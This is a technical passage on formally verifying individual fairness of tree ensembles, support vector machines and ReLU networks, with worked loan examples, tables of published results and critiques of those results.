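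In the proof, a value can be chosen for each feature separately because a box lets every feature vary independently. The same argument covers categorical features under the one-hot constraints. The leaf's conditions on a feature's one-hot columns leave a set of possible categories, and the leaf is reachable if every such set contains a category that the similarity relation allows. The check is therefore also complete for category relations and for combined relations that allow both kinds of change at once.

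The argument fails for splits that compare two features. Suppose a path requires age ≥ amount, then age ≤ 0.6, then amount > 0.8. Nobody can satisfy all three conditions. But after the first test, the analysis keeps the smallest box around the part of our applicant's box where age ≥ amount, and that box runs from 0.5 to 0.9 in both features. It contains the point with age 0.5 and amount 0.9, which passes the last two tests, so the analysis wrongly marks the leaf as reachable. For these trees, Ranzato and Zanella suggest richer abstract domains such as octagons, which can also bound sums and differences of two features.

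### From one tree to a forest

A random forest combines many trees by voting or averaging their scores. A boosted ensemble, where training adds each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, sums the scores. In both cases, certifying each tree separately doesn't settle whether the ensemble's decision is stable. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that split the same feature at 10, 12 and 17. A person has the value 11, and similar people may differ by up to 2, so their values range from 9 to 13. Within that range, the first tree votes "refuse" only at 10 or below, the second only above 12, and the third never. The first two trees are unstable, but they never vote "refuse" for the same value, so at least two of the three trees always vote "grant".

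In principle, Silva reduces a forest to a single tree by stacking a copy of the second tree on each leaf of the first, and so on. Each leaf of the stacked tree then represents a combination of leaves, one from each original tree. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, prove that the boxes of these combinations don't overlap, they cover the whole input space, and the forest gives a single answer within each. The proof from the previous section therefore also applies to forests.

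However, the number of combinations is the product of the trees' leaf counts. An example by Zhao and colleagues, with trees of 3, 4 and 2 leaves, has 24 combinations, while fifty trees with 30 leaves each have about 7 × 10⁷³. Many combinations are contradictory, but avoiding the rest is hard in general. Calzavara and colleagues cite a proof by Kantchelian and colleagues that verifying the robustness of tree ensembles is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every forest.

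Silva avoids building the stacked tree in full. It starts with the similar set as one block and makes a quick estimate. For each tree, it finds the reachable leaves and takes the lowest and highest score they give to each label, then adds these bounds over all trees. A label drops out if its highest possible total is below another label's lowest. There are then three possibilities:

- Only the person's own label remains, so the block needs no further work.
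- Her label has dropped out, so everyone in the block is a counterexample and Silva stops.
- Other labels remain beside hers, so Silva cuts the block along the leaves of the next tree and estimates each piece again.

The estimate is sound, but it is incomplete because it adds up the worst leaves of different trees even when no single input reaches them all. On the three-tree example, it gives between one and three votes for "grant" over the block from 9 to 13, which leaves the block undecided. If the block is cut at 10, only the first tree votes "refuse" from 9 to 10, and only the second tree can vote "refuse" above 10. Both smaller blocks are therefore certified without cutting along the second or third tree.

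Silva examines the blocks in order of how likely they are to contain a counterexample, according to a heuristic. This best-first search speeds up the analysis of unfair cases, where one counterexample is enough. It doesn't help with fair cases, because a proof has to cover every block.

Anyone reimplementing the 2020 pseudocode would need to change two things. First, when it cuts a block, it stores the leaf's entire box instead of the part inside the block, which the paper's own conditions require. Second, it reports stability as soon as the set of possible labels equals the set of labels at x. If the forest ties between "grant" and "refuse" at x, these sets are equal before the analysis begins, even if a similar person is clearly refused. Reporting stability in this case fits the 2020 definition of stability, which pools the labels of everyone in the set, but not the later definition of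 fairness, which compares people one by one. Ties probably had little effect on the published fairness rates, since Ranzato and colleagues tried only odd limits on the number of trees (5, 15, 25 and so on).

Ranzato and Zanella compared Silva with VoTE, an earlier verifier that also divides the input space into boxes. On images of handwritten digits, Silva was faster on seven of the eight ensembles that both tools finished. On the largest of these, which had 100 boosted trees, Silva took 147 seconds to analyse the 10,000 test images and VoTE took 974. The two tools' robustness rates differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, and Ranzato and Zanella don't explain why. The reported accuracies also differ, so the tools evidently analysed separately trained ensembles, and the gap isn't evidence of an error in either tool. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes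 another approach, which translates a tree into a program without loops and analyses that program. This approach is incomplete for ensembles, unlike Silva and VoTE.

### When the time runs out

A few inputs can take up most of the verification time. Ranzato and Zanella tested an ensemble of 25 boosted trees on a dataset of electric motor signals, and verification took 0.82 seconds per input on average. The slowest tenth of the inputs averaged 8.12 seconds and so accounted for about 99% of the total time, and the slowest input took almost 23 minutes.

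Silva therefore stops at a time limit for each input and leaves the input undecided if several labels remain. In their 2020 experiments, Ranzato and Zanella accounted for undecided inputs by reporting the share of stable inputs as an interval. For one forest of 50 trees, this share was 35.1% ± 1.7 with a limit of one second.

An interrupted run can be more informative if the verifier computes bounds on the score. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) treats verification as an optimisation problem, and its algorithm, Veritas, can give lower and upper bounds at any time. Suppose the bank grants a loan when the score is positive, and the analyst wants the lowest score in a box. If the lower bound is above zero when time runs out, everyone in the box gets the loan, even if the exact minimum is unknown.

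### The 2021 results for random forests

Ranzato and colleagues used scikit-learn to train random forests on five datasets, without trying to make the forests fair, and checked their fairness for every person or community in the test sets. The table gives the fairness rates and the average time per input.

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Noise | Category | Combined | Time: noise / category / combined (ms) |
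|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,427 | 85.44% | 91.71% | 77.50% | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 147,219 | 35.51% | 48.01% | 30.87% | 0.47 / 0.36 / 0.61 |
| Communities and Crime | 14,148 | 31.83% | 86.22% | 32.08% | 2,025.13 / 0.12 / 2,028.47 |
| German Credit | 5,743 | 92.00% | 91.50% | 90.00% | 0.06 / 0.06 / 0.07 |
| Health | 2,558,676 | 47.66% | 7.84% | 2.91% | 0.91 / 1.40 / 3.10 |
| Average rate | | 58.49% | 65.06% | 46.67% | |

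The averages weight each dataset equally, although Health has 43,683 test patients and German Credit only 200 borrowers. Pooling all 60,398 test rows lowers the rates to about 57%, 30% and 22%. Most of the drop comes from the category relation on Health, which allows sex and age group to change. The Health forest gives the same prediction across all these changes for only 8% of patients. Age is a strong predictor of mortality, so training a forest only for accuracy favors using it.

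Certification time depends more on how many combinations of leaves the similar set can reach than on the size of the forest. The Health forest has about 180 times as many leaves as the Crime forest, yet its noise check took less than a thousandth of the time. Most columns in the Crime data are numerical measures, so a noise box probably straddles splits in many trees at once. Changing only the state keeps all these measures fixed, and that check took 0.12 milliseconds.

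The Crime row also breaks anti-monotonicity, probably because the time limit interrupted some runs. Retraining the forest between the two tests could also explain this, but the paper lists only one accuracy and one size for each forest.

The changes in average time also suggest that some runs were interrupted. Going from noise to the combined relation raised the average time by 30% on COMPAS and more than tripled it on Health, but raised it by less than 0.2% on Crime. We would expect such a small change on Crime if roughly the same few communities hit the same time limit in both tests and accounted for nearly all of the total time. A community whose analysis takes about as long as the limit could then finish in one test and not in the other.

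The paper doesn't give the time limit or the number of undecided cases. The default limit is one second, according to the documentation reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Silva* (2019), but the noise test took 808 seconds for the 399 communities, an average of about two seconds each, so it can't have used a strict one-second limit. If the limit was 60 seconds, as in part of the comparison with VoTE, at most 13 communities can have reached it, and the true rate is at most 35.1%. If the limit was 10 seconds, up to 80 could have reached it, and the true rate could be as high as 51.9%.

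### Newer verifiers

Restricting the forest can make verification faster. Calzavara and colleagues define a large-spread forest as one in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the tolerance apart. A box around a person can then straddle a given feature's thresholds in only one tree. The three-tree example is not large-spread, because its thresholds of 10 and 12 would have to be more than 4 apart. In a large-spread forest, changes that push one tree to its worst leaf don't interfere with those that affect another. Under a noise relation, some input therefore reaches the worst leaf of every tree at once, so Silva's quick estimate would be exact for two labels.

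*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosted trees. It proves that verification takes polynomial time when each feature has its own tolerance, as in a noise relation, but remains NP-hard for other norms. The paper's method was up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing verifiers on ordinary boosted ensembles. Category changes don't fit the definition directly, because every tree that splits on sex uses a threshold between 0 and 1. For a relation with few categories, the analyst can hold the category fixed and run the noise check once for each category.

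Exact verification of ordinary forests can still be slow. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, growing exponentially with model size. In its tests, boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests. Ranzato and Zanella found the same on handwritten digits but the opposite on the motor signals, so the type of ensemble alone doesn't predict the difficulty.

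Recent work on fairness has mostly moved from checking single people to analyzing the whole input space. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the regions where changing a sensitive feature can change the output substantially, and Zhao and colleagues bound the share of inputs that are treated unfairly. Analyzing the whole space is harder, and the models tested are smaller. Naik and colleagues used up to 100 trees of depth at most 6, or no more than 6,400 leaves. The Health forest that Silva checked one patient at a time in 2021 had about 400 times as many leaves.

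## Certifying support vector machines

A support vector machine, unlike a decision tree, computes a score by adding and multiplying the columns, and the sign of the score decides the label. Ranzato and Zanella built the verifier SAVer, which runs this computation on whole sets of inputs, and Pal and colleagues extended it to individual fairness. In 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* reported no other known verification method for these models.

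### The score and its kernels

Training a linear support vector machine means finding the flat boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training points. Only some of the training points determine this boundary, and these are the support vectors. A machine with support vectors x₁, …, x_N gives a person z the score

D(z) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, z) − b.

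Here yᵢ is the label of the support vector xᵢ, coded as +1 or −1, wᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant. This is the dual form of the classifier. The function k, called the kernel, compares the person with a support vector. There are three common choices:

- linear: k(x, z) = x · z, the sum of the products of matching columns;
- polynomial: k(x, z) = (x · z + c)ᵖ;
- radial: k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), which is 1 if the two coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

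With the polynomial and radial kernels, the boundary can curve.

### Evaluating the score on a set

SAVer starts from an abstract value that covers everyone similar to a given person. It computes the score on this value, replacing each addition, multiplication and exponential with a sound abstract counterpart, and gets an interval that contains every similar person's score. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, all these people get the same label and SAVer certifies the person. Otherwise, the case stays undecided.

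Pal and colleagues illustrate this with a toy linear machine. Its support vectors are (−0.5, 1) with label −1 and (0.5, −1) with label +1, both weights are 0.5, and b is 0. If both features range over [−1, 1], their affine forms are ε₁ and ε₂, and the score is

−0.5(−0.5ε₁ + ε₂) + 0.5(0.5ε₁ − ε₂) = 0.5ε₁ − ε₂.

The score ranges from −1.5 to 1.5 over the whole square, so SAVer can't certify the square. On a smaller set, with x₁ in [0.2, 0.6] and x₂ in [−0.8, −0.4], the score lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so SAVer certifies that set.

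The refusal to certify the whole square is correct, because the input (1, −1) scores 1.5 and the input (−1, 1) scores −1.5. Ranzato and Zanella prove that such a refusal is always correct for a linear machine with two labels if the starting set is a box. Collecting the terms for each column, which here gives 0.5x₁ − x₂, leaves each column occurring only once, so both ends of the interval are the scores of actual corners of the box. If the interval has values on both sides of zero, the machine is therefore unfair.

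An analysis with boxes needs this rewriting. Suppose another machine has the support vectors (1, 1) with label +1 and (1, −1) with label −1, again with weights of 0.5. Its score simplifies to x₂. For x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.4], the simplified score lies in [0.2, 0.4], so it is always positive. Boxes applied to the dual form give [−0.8, 1.4], because they treat the two occurrences of x₁ as independent. Affine forms avoid this problem because the two x₁ terms cancel.

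With more than two labels, verification is no longer exact, even for a linear machine. The usual approach is to train one machine for each pair of labels and let them vote. In an example by Ranzato and Zanella with five labels, two similar inputs both give label 1 three votes, more than any other label gets. But label 1 loses to label 5 on the first input and to label 4 on the second. A verifier that tracks only the possible winners of each pair can guarantee label 1 just two votes and has to allow label 5 up to four, so it can't certify this case even though it is fair.

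### The error added by nonlinear kernels

Suppose the bank uses a radial machine that only reads age. It has one support vector aged 37.5 with the label "grant" and one aged 32.5 with the label "refuse". Their standardised ages are 0.25 and −0.25. With γ = 1, weights of 1 and b = 0, the score is

D(z) = exp(−(z − 0.25)²) − exp(−(z + 0.25)²).

A 48-year-old has a standardised age of 1.3, so with a threshold of 0.3 her box runs from 1.0 to 1.6. The true score falls from 0.36 to 0.13 across this box, so everyone in it gets the loan. However, the box analysis bounds the two exponentials separately, the first in [0.16, 0.57] and the second in [0.03, 0.21]. Their difference then lies in [−0.05, 0.54], which contains both negative and positive scores, so the analysis cannot decide the case. The lower bound comes from subtracting the second term for a 45-year-old from the first term for a 51-year-old.

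Affine forms keep track of the fact that both terms depend on the same age. SAVer writes the age as 1.3 + 0.3ε and replaces each curved function with a straight line, plus an error term that covers the largest gap between the line and the curve. Both exponentials fall as ε rises, so much of their variation cancels in the subtraction. The result is 0.246 − 0.122ε, with an error of at most 0.081 either way. It therefore lies between 0.04 and 0.45, and because this range is entirely positive, it is enough for a certificate. The errors of the two exponentials add up, though, so the total error could be much larger in a real machine, which may have thousands of support vectors.

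The abstraction can add an error term that the true score does not have. Pal and colleagues give their toy machine the polynomial kernel (x · z + 1)² and obtain the score ε₁ − 2ε₂ + ε_r, where ε_r collects the approximation errors. But the two support vectors are exact opposites, so the squares cancel and the true score is exactly x₁ − 2x₂.

Affine forms aren't always tighter than boxes, so SAVer runs both on nonlinear machines and keeps the overlap of the two intervals. Ranzato and Zanella's example is the score

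(1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)²

with both features in [−1, 1]. Boxes give [−4, 16] and affine forms, calculated correctly, give [−7, 15], so the overlap is [−4, 15].

Both of these printed calculations understate the error term. In the toy machine, its coefficient is given as 1 instead of 1.125, apparently because the calculation considered only the corners of the square. In the second example, Ranzato and Zanella subtract one error from the other instead of adding them, and get [−6, 14], which leaves out the score of 15 at the input (1, −1). An error term that is too small can produce a false certificate. These mistakes may be only in the papers, but anyone using or rewriting the software should test it by scoring many random inputs from a box and checking that every score falls inside the computed interval.

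### Adding the categories

With the One-Hot domain, SAVer adds one interval per category column to the numerical part of the score. In the earlier mixed example, this gives [2, 12], which is wider than the true [3, 11] but still enough for a certificate.

Such a sum suits a linear kernel, but the other kernels multiply numerical and categorical contributions. If s and t are the squared distances in the two groups of columns, the radial kernel is exp(−γ(s + t)) = exp(−γs) · exp(−γt). The procedure in Pal and colleagues' 2022 version handles these products better because it analyses all columns together in affine form before it singles out the valid categories.

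### Results on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Pal and colleagues trained machines with each kernel and chose settings that gave high balanced accuracy. They used the noise, category and combined relations described earlier, with a noise threshold of 0.05. The table gives the certified rates in percent. Where two figures appear, the first is for affine forms alone and the second for affine forms with the One-Hot domain.

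| Dataset | Kernel | Balanced accuracy | Noise | Category | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | linear | 75.6 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 91.6 |
| Adult | radial | 72.0 | 94.8 → 97.5 | 42.4 → 97.9 | 37.2 → 95.4 |
| Adult | polynomial | 76.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | linear | 64.1 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 94.9 |
| COMPAS | radial | 63.1 | 91.8 → 94.4 | 71.6 → 97.5 | 66.9 → 89.3 |
| COMPAS | polynomial | 63.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
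| German Credit | linear | 70.8 | 87.5 | 94.5 | 81.5 |
| German Credit | radial | 74.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 → 82.0 | 0.0 |
| German Credit | polynomial | 71.8 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 10.0 |

The category relation has no threshold, so its rates can be compared with those of the random forests in the previous section. When race may change on COMPAS, the linear SVM is fair for at least 99.5% of defendants, against 48% for the random forest. The gap is wider on Health, where sex and age group may change. The 2022 version reports 96.1% for a linear SVM, while the random forest reached 7.8%.

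The One-Hot domain matters most for radial machines. On Health, it raised the certified rate under category changes from 0.8% to 94.1%, according to the 2022 version. It also raised the certified rates under noise on Adult and COMPAS, which is odd because the noise relation doesn't change any categories. Pal and colleagues don't explain this increase.

Some of the published figures need correcting. For the radial machine on Adult, the main table gives 95.4% as the certified rate under the combined relation. This is probably a mistake, because a second table in both versions gives 92.2% as the certified rate and 95.4% as the upper bound from a search for counterexamples, so 92.2% is the safer figure. On Communities and Crime, the 2022 version reports certified rates of 90.2% under noise and 91.0% under the combined relation, but by anti-monotonicity the noise figure should be at least 91.0%.

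The near-zero certification rates mostly reflect the verifier's imprecision. For the polynomial-kernel SVM on Adult, SAVer certified four or five of the 15,060 people under the combined relation. The search found counterexamples for only 10.5% of the 15,060, which leaves almost 90% undecided.

The training settings probably contribute to this imprecision. Training caps each support vector's weight at a chosen limit, which was 0.05 for the radial machines on Adult and COMPAS but 10 on German Credit. Larger weights multiply the approximation errors. The German Credit machine also had a γ five times as large, which makes the exponentials change faster. In the 2022 version's tests on Communities and Crime, settings with higher balanced accuracy had lower certified rates, and the rates changed more steeply than the accuracy. Someone who needs certificates should therefore compare several settings,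 including a linear machine. On German Credit, the linear machine's balanced accuracy is 3.3 percentage points below the radial machine's, but its certified rate under the combined relation is 81.5% instead of zero.

Pal and colleagues report that one affine analysis of the radial machine on Adult, with the One-Hot domain, took 0.48 seconds. At that speed, checking the whole test set would take about two hours, though they don't report how long the fairness checks took. The time grows with the number of support vectors, since the analysis evaluates the kernel once for each.

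### A tighter verifier and an attack study

Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, certify a person with a positive score by bounding the lowest score in her box. They write the machine as a small neural network and relax the equations that connect its layers. A solution may then violate an equation, but the violation is multiplied by a chosen multiplier and added to the score being minimised. For any multipliers, the minimum of the relaxed problem is never above the true minimum, so a positive value certifies the person. Their tool, SDVer, adjusts the multipliers step by step to raise this bound.

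Liu and colleagues compared SDVer with SAVer on pairs of image classes, using 100 test images. The two tools certified the same share of images for linear kernels. SDVer certified as many images or slightly more for polynomial kernels, and clearly more for radial kernels, but it was no faster. Its bounds could help with the undecided cases above, although Liu and colleagues did not test it on tabular data or category changes.

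In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked neural networks and a family of kernel models that includes support vector machines, using image data and tabular data such as Adult. Under attack, the kernel models kept their accuracy better than networks with standard training, by up to 40 percentage points on some multiclass tasks. This makes it more plausible that many undecided cases are stable, but a failed attack does not prove stability.

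### Abstract feature importance

The affine form of the score also shows which features the score depends on. If the result is a₀ + Σ aᵢεᵢ + a_rε_r, Pal and colleagues call |aᵢ| the abstract feature importance of feature i. In the toy linear machine, x₁ has importance 0.5 and x₂ has importance 1. The measure describes the model in general when computed over the whole input space, and one person's case when computed over her similar set.

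The local version shows a fairness auditor how much each feature can reduce a person's margin. In the bank's linear model, the applicant's score is 0.8 + 0.3ε₁ − 0.3ε₂, so age and amount can each shift it by up to 0.3, which together isn't enough to bring it down to zero. If a case is undecided, the auditor can start with the feature that has the largest coefficient. The calculation doesn't need a dataset or correct labels.

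The measure can also point to proxies. In a machine trained on Adult, the 2022 version gave the columns "wife" and "husband" different importances, which a check that only changes the sex column would not reveal. But equal importances do not show equal treatment, because the measure drops the sign. In a linear machine, the two columns for sex have the weights w and −w, as explained earlier, so their importances are always equal. Switching sex still shifts the score by 2|w|, so the auditor should compare the signed coefficients.

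An importance of zero doesn't prove that a feature has no influence either. One of Pal and colleagues' example machines has the score

2x₁² + 2(2 + √2)x₂ + 1,

with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −1/(2 + √2) and 0. They calculate an importance of 0 for x₁, since the square has no linear part on this range and its whole effect goes into the error term. Yet at the lowest value of x₂ the score is 2x₁² − 1, which is −1 when x₁ is 0 and 1 when x₁ is 1. Changing x₁ alone can reverse the decision.

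Pal and colleagues compared their measure with permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a dataset and records how much the model's performance drops. As a baseline, they sampled random inputs, changed one numerical feature at a time, and counted how often the label changed. They converted all three measures into whole-number grades and calculated the distance between each method's grades and the baseline's. The table shows the distances for ten features of German Credit, along with correlations calculated from the published grades.

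| Kernel | Abstract importance: distance | Correlation | Permutation importance: distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 1.00 | 0.97 | 3.16 | 0.58 |
| radial | 1.73 | 0.88 | 4.24 | 0.14 |
| polynomial | 4.47 | −0.06 | 5.74 | −0.57 |

Abstract importance is closer to the baseline for all three kernels, but for the polynomial machine it is not a useful guide to stability, because giving every feature a grade of 6 would have produced a distance of only 3.46. Across the nine machines on the three datasets, permutation importance did better only for the polynomial machine on COMPAS, which Pal and colleagues attribute to the imprecise analysis of that kernel. Abstract importance is also much faster to compute. For the radial machine on Adult, it took 0.48 seconds, while permutation importance took seven hours.

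## Certifying neural networks around one person

A neural network computes its score in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and usually applies ReLU, the function max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into 0. The weighted sum plus the constant is affine, like the score of a linear support vector machine, so ReLU is the only nonlinear step. ReLU needs approximation only if its input can be positive for some people similar to a given person and negative for others.

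### Passing a set through the layers

Suppose a neuron computes z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. With boxes, interval arithmetic gives bounds l and u on z, and ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. These bounds are exact for a single neuron in the first layer. But the neurons in a layer share their inputs, and boxes bound each neuron separately, so the next layer may combine values that cannot occur together.

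A zonotope preserves the dependence between neurons. It writes every neuron as an affine form over the same noise symbols, so computing a weighted sum only requires multiplying and adding coefficients. Symbolic linear bounds instead give each neuron two linear expressions in the previous layer's values, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it. To find a lower bound on the score, the verifier replaces neurons that have positive weights with their lower expressions and neurons that have negative weights with their upper ones, layer by layer, until only the input features remain.

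Suppose the bank uses a network that reads the standardised age x and a column m, which is 1 for men and 0 for women:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3 − 0.25m.

The bank grants the loan if the score is positive. A 45-year-old woman has x = 1.0 and m = 0, and with a threshold of 0.3 her similar set under the noise relation is x in [0.7, 1.3], or ages 42 to 48. Boxes give h₁ in [0.7, 1.3] and h₂ in [0.2, 0.8], so the score lies in

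[0.7 − 0.8 − 0.3, 1.3 − 0.2 − 0.3] = [−0.4, 0.8],

and the case stays undecided. The lower bound combines the h₁ of a 42-year-old with the h₂ of a 48-year-old. With linear expressions, both ReLUs have positive inputs throughout, so h₁ = x and h₂ = x − 0.5. The score is x − (x − 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.2 for every age in the range, which certifies her.

If sex may change as well, men in the same age range score 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 and the bank refuses them. The network is therefore unfair around this woman, and a more precise abstraction could not certify it there. Running the network once on a 45-year-old man confirms the counterexample.

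Letting m range over the whole interval [0, 1] could cause false alarms, as it does for forests. The One-Hot domain doesn't solve this problem for networks, because it tracks each column separately and the first layer combines them. The analyst can instead run one analysis for each combination of categories.

### A ReLU whose sign is unknown

When the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative l to a positive u, no single linear expression describes the output h exactly. The tightest convex description is a triangle:

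h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality bounds h from above by the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so they cannot represent a triangle and use a band between two parallel lines instead. With λ = u/(u − l), the band is λz ≤ h ≤ λz − λl, and a fresh noise symbol accounts for its width. Symbolic linear bounds keep the upper side of the triangle and use a single lower bound h ≥ αz, where α can be 0, 1 or any value in between.

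A 42-year-old man has x = 0.7 and m = 1. Under noise alone, x ranges from 0.4 to 1.0, and the input of the second ReLU ranges from −0.1 to 0.5. The true score rises from −0.15 to −0.05 and then stays there, so the bank refuses every man in the range.

| Method | Computed range of the score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | −0.65 to 0.45 | undecided |
| Zonotope | −0.15 to 0.03 | undecided |
| Linear bounds with h₂ ≥ 0 | −0.15 to 0.45 | undecided |
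| Linear bounds with h₂ ≥ x − 0.5 | −0.15 to −0.05 | certified |

The zonotope represents the input as x = 0.7 + 0.3ε₁. The band gives h₂ = 0.208 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.042ε₂, and the score becomes −0.058 + 0.05ε₁ − 0.042ε₂. Its maximum is slightly above zero, which prevents a certificate.

The choice of lower line can therefore determine whether a case is certified, although every permitted choice is sound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. Some error usually remains in larger networks. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (2021) describes this loss of precision as the main difficulty with convex domains, because the graph of a ReLU is not convex and errors can add up across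 many neurons.

### Replacing the approximation with exact optimisation

Ruoss and colleagues avoid the approximation by handing the network to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs. Such a solver maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU of unknown sign, the program has a variable i that is either 0 or 1, and the constraints

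h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · i, h ≤ z − l(1 − i).

The constraints force h = z if i = 1 and h = 0 if i = 0. The published version has z · i instead of u · i, but that multiplies two variables, so the program would not be linear. Together with the exact encoding of similar people described earlier, these constraints describe the network's behaviour on the similar set without spurious values.

If i can take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper constraints together become h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle. The exact program and the convex approximation thus differ only in whether i must be a whole number. If it must, the solver may have to try many combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional ReLU of unknown sign.

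Ruoss and colleagues compared the convex and exact versions on Adult under the noise relation, using a network with 200 hidden neurons that passes 200 values to a classifier. The convex version certified 91.4% of the test set at 1.13 seconds per person, and the exact version certified 92.6% at 31.9 seconds. The exact version certified about 180 more of the 15,060 people. Checking everyone one after another would take almost five hours with the convex version and five and a half days with the exact one.

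### Splitting the proof between two parties

Personal data is often held by one company and classified by another, or by separate teams in the same company. Ruoss and colleagues designed their method for this situation. A regulator defines the similarity relation. A data producer trains an encoder f, a network that turns each person x into a shorter vector z = f(x), called a latent representation. A data consumer trains a classifier g on these vectors, so the complete model is M(x) = g(f(x)).

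To certify a person, the producer computes how far the encoder can move anyone similar to her:

ε = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ over all x′ in P_S(x).

This is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The solver finds the maximum for each coordinate separately, and the producer passes z and the largest of these values to the consumer. The consumer then has to show that for every label y′ other than y = M(x),

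max (g_y′(z′) − g_y(z′)) < 0 over all z′ within ε of z,

where g_y is the classifier's score for label y. The theorem states that if this holds, M gives everyone similar to x the same label as x.

The proof is short. By the definition of ε, the encoder maps every similar person to a point within ε of z. The consumer has checked that label y has the highest score at every such point, so every similar person gets label y. The theorem statement has y as the "true label", but the proof sets it equal to M(x). A consumer who used the recorded label instead would also be checking correctness, and could never certify a person whom the model misclassifies.

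The consumer doesn't need the similarity relation or the person's original record, and can use any method for proving robustness in the second step. However, the consumer has to trust the producer's radius, because the certificate can be false if the reported value is too small. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the producer deliberately learns a discriminatory representation or ignores the similarity relation.

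The division also loses precision, even though the solver is exact on both sides. Suppose the encoder in the bank's example outputs (h₁, h₂) and the consumer computes h₁ − h₂ − 0.3, with sex left out. For the 45-year-old woman, z = (1.0, 0.5) and ε = 0.3. The consumer has to consider every point in the square around z, including (0.7, 0.8), which scores −0.4. No similar person maps to that point, but the consumer doesn't know this, so it cannot certify her. The result is the same as with boxes, because the consumer receives only a box.

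For a consumer with a linear score w · z + b, the second step needs no solver. The earlier bound on how far noise can shift a linear score applies, so the certificate exists exactly when

|w · z + b| > ε Σ |wⱼ|.

The woman's score is 0.2 and the weights are 1 and −1, so the encoder would have to bring ε below 0.1. The producer could also pass on the maximum εⱼ for each coordinate j instead of only the largest. The solver has already computed these values, and using them would shrink the term on the right to Σ εⱼ|wⱼ|.

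### Training the encoder and the classifier

The producer trains the encoder to keep similar people within a distance δ of each other, a target that the two parties agree in advance. Each training step has two parts. The first searches for a similar person x* whom the encoder moves as far as possible from x. The second adjusts the encoder to reduce

classification loss + γ · fairness loss,

where the fairness loss grows with max(‖f(x) − f(x*)‖∞ − δ, 0). It is zero once the distance is at most δ, and γ sets its weight. The classification loss comes from an auxiliary classifier that predicts the correct label from z. Without it, the encoder could satisfy the fairness term by mapping everybody to the same point.

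The search for x* takes 25 gradient steps and returns to the permitted set after each one. For numerical features, this means clipping values that fall outside the threshold. For categories, Ruoss and colleagues let each column take any value from 0 to 1 as long as the columns sum to 1, so a training example can be 20% one race, 30% another and 50% a third. Such examples aren't valid inputs, but they can't invalidate a certificate because the later proof allows only valid categories.

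The consumer trains the classifier against the worst change of up to δ in each coordinate of z. This raised the certified rate by at most about 7 percentage points for logistic regression, a linear classifier. The increase was much larger for a classifier with two hidden layers of 20 neurons on Health, from 34% to 70.8% under the combined relation, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

### The results of Ruoss and colleagues

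The main experiments used logistic regression on top of small encoders, which had one hidden layer of 20 neurons (none for Law School) and produced 20 latent values. Each table cell gives the certified rate under ordinary training (γ = 0), then under fairness training, with accuracy in brackets. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Noise | Category | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 59.0 → 97.8 (83.0 → 81.4) | 79.9 → 100 (83.3 → 83.1) | 47.5 → 97.6 (83.3 → 81.3) |
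| COMPAS | 32.1 → 79.0 (65.8 → 63.4) | 90.9 → 100 (65.6 → 66.3) | 30.9 → 75.6 (65.6 → 63.7) |
| Communities and Crime | 7.4 → 66.9 (84.4 → 83.1) | 78.3 → 100 (84.4 → 83.9) | 6.2 → 63.3 (84.4 → 81.5) |
| German Credit | 71.0 → 97.5 (76.5 → 74.0) | 88.5 → 100 (76.0 → 75.5) | 68.0 → 95.5 (76.0 → 70.0) |
| Health | 75.4 → 97.8 (80.8 → 81.1) | 64.1 → 99.8 (80.7 → 80.9) | 24.7 → 97.3 (80.7 → 80.7) |
| Law School | 57.9 → 69.2 (84.4 → 84.6) | 25.6 → 51.1 (84.4 → 84.4) | 11.6 → 28.9 (84.4 → 84.5) |

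The certified rate rose most on Health under the combined relation, by 72.6 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. It rose from 49.3% to 94.6% on Adult under the conditional relation, and from 56.5% to 76.9% on Law School under the quantile relation. The average time per certificate ranged from 0.02 seconds on Law School to 1.23 seconds on Communities and Crime.

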